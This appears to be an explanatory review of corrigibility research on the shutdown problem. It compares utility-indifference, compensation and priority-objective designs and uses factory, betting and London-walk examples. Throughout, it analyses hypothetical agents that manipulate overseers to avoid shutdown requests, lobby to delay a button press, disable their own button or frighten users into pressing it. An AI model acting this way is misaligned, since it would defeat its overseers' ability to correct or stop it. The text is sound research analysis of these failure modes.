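The agent still has to plan for strange worlds, such as one where people press the button and nothing happens. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* argues that people in such a world might panic or try again, and that an agent should instead be indifferent between worlds where people choose one goal and worlds where they choose another.

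### What causal indifference guarantees

The fixed-weight method is the one that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference. They describe an agent as "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It obeys, so that the agent and all its sub-agents shut down whenever a person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever they can expect shutting down to be better for them than letting the agent continue.
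- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not be expected to harm the person. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Under their assumptions, the 2015 conditional compensation guarantees only a weaker version, in which the agent obeys the shutdown requests that actually occur. Causal indifference guarantees the full version, because the agent's score always includes a case where the request arrives, however unlikely that is.

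They give the two cases equal weight and subtract a penalty k if the agent fails to shut down, so the size of k serves the same purpose as q. Their proof requires a large k. If the agent can expect at most 100 from its normal goal, and a plan leaves a 1% chance that some part of the agent will not shut down, the proof uses a k above 2 × 100 / 0.01 = 20,000 to rule the plan out. Designers therefore need some idea of how much the agent can expect from its normal goal. The same difficulty with scale arose in 2014.

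The guarantee assumes that the person is vigilant, but the agent still has no motive to keep them so. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants to shut the system down half the time. The system can manipulate them for a small extra reward, which makes them fail to ask in half the cases where they should. Manipulation increases the system's reward when the person doesn't request a shutdown and doesn't reduce it when they do, so the system manipulates them and then obeys whatever they say. In a quarter of all cases, it continues when the person would have wanted it to stop. An agent with the 2015 compensation does the same.

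Carey and Everitt propose turning the three conditions into constraints and letting the agent maximise its reward only within them. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. If designers could specify that exactly, they could give it to the agent as its goal and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans in detail.

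Newer designs still try to address sub-agents. *A shutdown problem proposal* aims for an agent that wants its child agents, and their children, to respond to the shutdown button without manipulating it. A commenter thought the proposal was closely related to Taylor's method.

### Separate objectives in order of priority

In 2026, Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, judged that indifference methods remove some shutdown incentives but "fail to ensure honesty or inheritance". Nayebi's alternative doesn't try to balance a normal goal against a shutdown goal. It gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority:

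1. Wait for a person's approval. Waiting scores 1, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1.
2. Leave the off switch as it is. The agent loses points for any change it makes to the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Tell the truth. The agent scores 1 if all its statements are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects on what could be achieved later.
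5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the safety objectives. Suppose the task is worth between −50 and 50, and the smallest penalty for a lasting effect is 0.1. Weights of 1,553, 1,003, 1,002, 1,001 and 1 would satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent would then lose 1,003 by breaking a working switch, and could gain at most 100 on the task. This reverses the priority in Theorem 6, where the smallest gain on the task outweighed any damage to shutdown.

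Measuring the second objective against doing nothing avoids the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues, since the agent gets no credit for making the switch ever more secure. But it also discourages repairs. If a storm is about to destroy the switch, an agent that does nothing scores 0 on this objective, and one that saves the switch scores −1. Soares and colleagues had wanted agents to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. Unlike indifference, the third objective gives the agent a reason not to lie. But an agent that says nothing also gets the maximum score, so it has no reason to volunteer what its overseers need to know.

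Nayebi ensures inheritance by defining the action that creates a sub-agent as one that copies all five objectives into it. A theorem then limits the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible over many rounds, even if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. But the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to later rounds. If γ is the discount factor per round, 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted objectives' largest values must be smaller than each of three safety margins. One margin is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ has to be below 1/9, whereas it is 0.9 in Holtman's factory.

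Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite an agent's objectives. No general procedure can determine whether an altered agent will ever break the rules, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Auditors can still check efficiently whether an agent will break the rules within a limited number of steps.

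## Does the corrected agent still act as if the button will never be pressed?

Soares and colleagues proved that, until the press, their 2015 agent behaves like one that pursues U_N and is certain nobody will press the button. Critics have raised this objection against later designs too, but it can mean three different things:

- The agent acts as if nobody will press the button, so it ignores whatever a press would do to the world.
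- The agent acts as if a press will not change its goal. It may foresee the press and its effects, but it plans to keep pursuing its normal goal afterwards.
- The agent acts as if bad luck cannot happen when bad luck would lead to a press. This is why the mechanical arm appeals to it.

All three descriptions fit the 2015 agent. An agent with press-time compensation gains nothing from the arm, so it does take bad luck into account. It is less obvious whether this agent ignores the press itself or only the change of goal.

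### When a fixed payoff amounts to disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how an agent's reward can make it behave as if it held a false belief, which they call effective disbelief. Suppose an agent gets a fixed reward c if a coin lands heads and its ordinary reward R if the coin lands tails. Someone offers it a bet that pays 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. The agent accepts, because the loss on heads cannot change its fixed reward. An agent certain of tails would accept too.

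Their Theorem 13 generalises this to any unriggable event Z, meaning one whose probability the agent cannot affect. If the agent gets c when Z happens and R when it does not, its expected reward under a policy π is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z; π].

P(Z) and c are the same for every policy, so the agent ranks policies by the last factor alone, whatever the size of c. It would rank them the same way if it pursued R and thought Z impossible.

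Designers can use this deliberately. In the wristband example, they could let both of the robot's rewards count only when a human checks the person's ID, which happens at random 1% of the time. The robot then acts as if a human always checks. If a person looks old enough, giving a wristband is worth 1/3 to the robot, refusing one is worth 0 and asking for ID is worth −1/3. If the person looks too young, the values are −1/3, 0 and −2/3. So the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough and refuses those who look too young, even though a human rarely checks.

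The theorem does not apply directly to a shutdown button, because an agent can usually affect the chance of a press, and a fixed c would give it a reason to do so. The 2015 compensation replaces c with the U_N the agent expects if the button is not pressed. The agent therefore acts as if the button will never be pressed, even though it can affect the chance of a press.

In both cases, the agent acts as if the event will never happen because the score after the event does not depend on what happens when it occurs. Press-time compensation introduces this dependence, since the agent calculates the amount from the situation after the press.

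### A bet on the press and a bet on petrol cars

Two bets in the car factory show what the agent with Holtman's correction function, f_c, takes into account. When people press the button, the agent's total from then on equals what an agent with only the normal goal would get from the same state, which is normally 173.0 at the end of step 6.

Suppose that the agent is unsure whether people will press the button at the end of step 6, and that if they don't, they never will. A bookmaker offers the agent a bet on whether they will press it. If they don't, the factory gets enough extra capacity to build 10 more petrol cars in step 7. If they do, the factory must stand idle for that step.

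After a press, an agent with only the normal goal would lose 20 by standing idle and would get 153.0. An agent with only the shutdown goal would lose 10 and get 76.5. The compensation is therefore 153.0 − 76.5 = 76.5, and the real agent earns another 76.5 from electric cars, for a total of 153.0. If nobody presses, the agent gets 193.0. With a 90% chance of a press, taking the bet is worth

0.9 × 153.0 + 0.1 × 193.0 = 157.0,

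so the agent declines. It accepts only if it thinks a press is less likely than not, which is the correct price for a bet with equal stakes. An agent with the 2015 compensation would count only the 193.0 and accept, however likely the press was.

Now suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and the bookmaker offers a bet that the factory will still be making petrol cars in step 10. If the factory builds 10 petrol cars in that step, it gets one more for free. Otherwise, it must stand idle in step 11. The agent will have switched to electric cars by step 10, so it is sure to lose the bet.

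The corrected agent accepts the bet anyway. An agent with only the normal goal would keep building petrol cars after the button press and win the bet, which would raise its total from 173.0 to 174.4. An agent with only the shutdown goal would lose the bet and get 79.9 instead of 86.5. The corrected agent also gets 79.9, plus compensation of 174.4 − 79.9 = 94.5, so its total is 174.4. The lost production lowers its own earnings and the amount subtracted in the compensation equally, so the two reductions cancel.

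This agent would bet any stake. Even if losing the bet meant giving up all production from step 11 onwards, it would still expect 174.4. After the press, it would rather build 10 petrol cars in step 10 than lose the bet, even under its shutdown goal. The bookmaker could therefore get the agent to make some of the cars that people had pressed the button to stop.

The agent values the bet on the press correctly because the press is a physical event that still happens in the imagined future used for the compensation. But in that future the agent never changes its goal, so it misjudges any bet on its own later behaviour. A comment under *Double indifference is better indifference* described the same weakness in an agent that plans as if a press will fail. Such an agent will bet at any odds that it will never adopt its new goal, just as an agent with only its old goal would.

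### Equipment that the agent never uses

This matters even if nobody offers the agent a bet, because buying equipment is also a bet on how the agent will use it. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent can stop production for one step to upgrade its assembly line from 10 petrol cars per step to 20. It upgrades if the chance comes at step 3, 4, 5 or 6, but not at step 7, when people have already pressed the button.

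At step 6 the upgrade is useless. The agent loses that step's production, people press the button, and the agent then builds electric cars for as long as the factory runs.

| | No upgrade at step 6 | Upgrade at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars built in step 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Electric cars built in steps 7–25 | 190 | 190 |
| Total the agent expects from step 6 | 175.7 | 311.4 |

The higher expected total comes entirely from compensation. An agent with only the normal goal would build 20 petrol cars in each of the remaining 19 steps, and the corrected agent gets credit for those cars although nobody builds them. Holtman describes the first term of f_c as creating a "virtual universe" where the agent gets to use its new line.

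The agent also declines to improve equipment that it will need after the button is pressed. In a second simulation, it can stop production at step 3 to improve its electric line. It declines if the improved line would build 15 or 20 electric cars per step, and accepts if it would build 25 or more. Under the normal goal, 10 petrol cars are worth 20, so a line that builds 20 electric cars adds nothing. But after the press, that line would have doubled the value of production. Discounted back to step 3, this gain is about 57, compared with the 20 lost by stopping production.

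Holtman accepts this inefficiency in exchange for greater safety. In his later paper, he describes the result as "a type of bureaucratic blindness". He also interprets one of that paper's theorems as meaning that the agent plans on the assumption that its current goal will never change. This is the version of the critique that still applies to press-time compensation.

Holtman sometimes says, as shorthand, that the agent assumes nobody will ever press the button, but he warns that this is not completely accurate. The agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the button will be pressed, which affects its choices in some "corner cases". The bet on the press is one such case, since the agent would accept it at any odds if it assumed no press.

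### Side effects of a press

An agent that accounts for how pressing the button affects the world also has reasons to care whether it is pressed. Suppose pressing the button trips a circuit breaker and stops production for the next step. An agent with only the normal goal would lose 20, so the corrected agent's total at the press falls from 173.0 to 153.0. The compensation does not make up for this loss, because it covers only the change of goal.

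The corrected agent may then lobby to delay the press. With a lobbying power of 2, one round of lobbying in step 6 loses the agent 2 in reward and moves the stoppage from step 7 to step 9. Seen from step 6, the delay reduces the loss from the stoppage from 18.0 to 14.6, so the agent gains 1.4 overall. If a press brought the factory valuable new machinery instead, the agent could have a reason to lobby for an earlier press.

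The 2015 agent would not lobby in either case. It considers only worlds where nobody presses the button, so it does not care about the breaker or the machinery. This indifference leads it to accept terrible bets on whether the button will be pressed, and also keeps it from trying to avoid the side effects of a press.

The side effects of tampering matter in the same way, which is why Holtman's agent pressed or disabled its own button whenever doing so raised output by even 1%. His remedy, making tampering wasteful, works only if an agent whose sole goal was R_N would have no reason to manipulate the button.

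People's reactions are also side effects. For example, the sabotage of petrol production led the agent to lobby, even though the agent never provoked the attack. Holtman calls this "lobbying for other reasons". In the 2020 version of his original paper, he points out that an agent can lobby this way and still provably meet all five original requirements and the sixth he added, so the requirements are weaker than they look.

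### The dispute of 2025

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to their earlier criticism that the agent acts as if it were certain the button will never be pressed. They describe a computer scientist who suggests one way after another of getting an AI to accept a switch between two utility functions. Each suggestion fails, and they describe the last one only as "some other clever idea".

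They answer that this unnamed idea amounts to an AI believing that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to a press, and a press is impossible, the AI can conclude that setbacks are impossible too. In a footnote, they limit the claim to "some clever ideas" they have seen people propose.

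In September 2025 the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted this passage. A commenter used the example of Bob's walk across London to argue that press-time compensation fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals at any moment. They noted that the idea was close to Armstrong's, with a known fix for managing the news, and wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to treat the problem as open.

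The commenter is right about the behaviour in the passage. Suppose a road closure adds ten minutes to Bob's walk to the bridge, so that he expects to lose £30 instead of £20. If he then frightens Alice into pressing the button, the device calculates his payment from his current position, with the road closed. He still expects to lose £30, so he cannot escape a setback by linking it to a press. The passage accurately describes the 2015 agent, but it does not cover every scheme that uses compensation.

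Bob still acts as if his goal will never change, so he refuses to prepare for a press. Holtman's agent upgrades a line it will never use for the same reason. The commenter instead presents Bob's refusal as further evidence of his indifference.

The commenter's claim that Bob never has a reason to control the button is too strong. If the signal from Alice's transmitter also jammed the traffic lights, every press would delay him on the way to either place. Since the compensation covers only the difference between the two journeys, he would have a reason to keep her from pressing the button. The claim holds if a press only changes Bob's goal.

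Besides a safe switch, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an AI that would preserve the part of its code that makes the switch and install the same button in any machine it built. The London example involves neither requirement, and Holtman's correction deals with only the first unless designers add penalties.

They now wish they had called it the "preference-learning problem", because their real question was how an AI should let one more yes-or-no answer from people change what it wants. They list three ways this can go wrong. The AI might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy, or work out where the learning would eventually lead and then ignore people who say they have made a mistake. Of the three, compensation most directly addresses manipulation.

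Others in the discussion objected to the framework itself. One commenter argued that the 2015 paper covers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another took the record so far as evidence that no clever trick will make such agents easy to correct. How closely real AI systems resemble expected utility maximisers matters, but it does not affect whether compensation works for an agent that is one.

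### Sane bets and indifference

The conflict between pricing bets correctly and ignoring the button is not peculiar to Holtman's design. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, another LessWrong post, proves that no agent can always meet both of these conditions without having circular preferences:

- **Sane pure bets:** If two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
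- **Weak indifference:** If one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also a higher expected U_N given no press, the agent prefers it.

An agent that violates weak indifference gives up utility both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, to make one of those outcomes more likely.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on the winner. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who will urge the local king to surrender, so the country he visits will probably lose. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. In the table, the first letter is the country he visits and the second is the country the agent bets on.

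| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, so an agent that makes sane pure bets prefers NS. But SS gives 0.1 more than NS whoever wins, so under weak indifference the agent must prefer SS to NS. It must then prefer SN to SS to make sane pure bets, and NN to SN to satisfy weak indifference, so its preferences form a cycle. The post shows how to construct a similar example for any utility function that does not value all outcomes equally.

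Weak indifference follows from a more natural condition, which is that an agent is indifferent between two actions whenever they have the same expected U_N given a press and the same expected U_N given no press. Let action A have higher expected U_N than action B in both cases. Let a third action, C, have the same expected U_N as A in each case but make a press exactly as likely as B does. An agent that makes sane pure bets prefers C to B. The condition makes it indifferent between A and C, so it must prefer A to B.

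If a Northland win represents a button press, the 2015 agent looks only at the column for a Southland win, so it chooses SS, which satisfies weak indifference but has an expected value of only 0.1. In the post's more extreme example, a sealed bet is opened after 364 days and creates one paperclip if nobody pressed the button, but destroys a million if somebody did. A 2015 agent that wants paperclips accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is.

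A press-time agent would refuse the sealed bet unless it thought the chance of the button being pressed was below about one in a million. The long delay makes no difference, because the paperclips will be destroyed whatever goal the agent has by then. In the war example, the agent chooses by the last column, so it picks NS or SN. It prefers NS to SS even though SS yields more whoever wins, which violates weak indifference.

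In the factory, this means that if the agent were allowed to bet on whether its button will be pressed, it would have a reason to lobby for the outcome it bet on.

The press-time agent also violates sane pure bets, but in different situations. Upgrading the petrol line at step 6 does not change the chance of a press and leaves the factory with 10 fewer petrol cars, yet the agent prefers to upgrade because it values what it would have built if its goal had stayed the same. The proof shows that every design must violate at least one of the two conditions, and this one violates both.

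Armstrong found that fixed weights cause trouble with bets. Designs based on causal interventions have trouble with bets too. The LessWrong post *stop buttons and causal graphs* proposed another such design, but its author has since marked it as obsolete because it "will not make correct side bets" on whether the button will be pressed.

It may be a mistake to require sane pure bets at all. A commenter on the impossibility proof imagines an AI asked to make humans more intelligent. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the button is almost certain not to be pressed either way, sane pure bets require the AI to release the virus, because it works sooner and scores higher under U_N.

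None of the compensation formulas would prevent this either. They remove the reason to use the virus to avoid shutdown, but the AI would still want to use it to get faster results. The post concludes that designers should look for agents that violate one or both conditions in limited ways that people can predict and accept.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise expected utility. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent meets six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with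 one.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack one. In Thornley's example, an agent has either a short life or a long one, and discovers between 0 and 5 facts in it. For lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent meets the theorem's conditions, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

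One of the conditions is Option Set Independence, which requires that the agent's preference between two prospects not depend on what else it could choose. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's 2015 correction violate it. Suppose a compensated agent has found 3 facts when people shut it down, and shutting down has no value of its own. If it could have found 2 more, its compensation is 2 and it values its short life at 5. If it could have found no more, it values the same life at 3. It therefore prefers this life to a long one with 4 facts in the first situation, but prefers the long one in the second.

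Another way to describe the escape is to include in each outcome how many more facts the agent could have found. Thornley's outcomes are complete sequences of states and actions, and a complete enough record of the state would show this number. The agent's preferences then no longer change with its options, so the Second Theorem applies, but it does little harm. The agent may well prefer some long lives to some short ones, but when it has to choose whether to influence the button, the compensation makes shutting down and carrying on equally good for it at that point.

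The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one willing to accept less now for more later, will sometimes also accept less now to prevent or cause a later press of the button. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

This theorem depends on a condition called Pareto Indifference, which says that two lives are equally good if the agent achieves its goals to the same extent at every step and people press the button at the same time. Compensated agents violate this condition if achievement means the number of facts found. For example, two agents may each find 3 facts and shut down at the same moment, but the one with better prospects receives more compensation.

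So the theorems do not show that a compensated agent must resist or seek shutdown. The First Theorem becomes relevant again when a press has side effects. The agent whose factory has the circuit breaker prefers the outcome without a press, and it will prevent a press if it can do so without giving anything up. The theorem does not cover managing the news. Building the mechanical arm changes what is likely to follow a press, and in the theorem's setting the agent's choice cannot do that.

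Thornley thinks that Armstrong's approach shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents are unsafe to shut down. Thornley is exploring a different approach, training agents to violate Completeness, the condition that an agent can always rank two prospects or judge them equally good. An agent without complete preferences could lack any preference between a short life and a long one, and still lack one after somebody made the long life slightly better. By contrast, a compensated agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, so even a small side effect of pressing the button is enough to make it prefer one of them.
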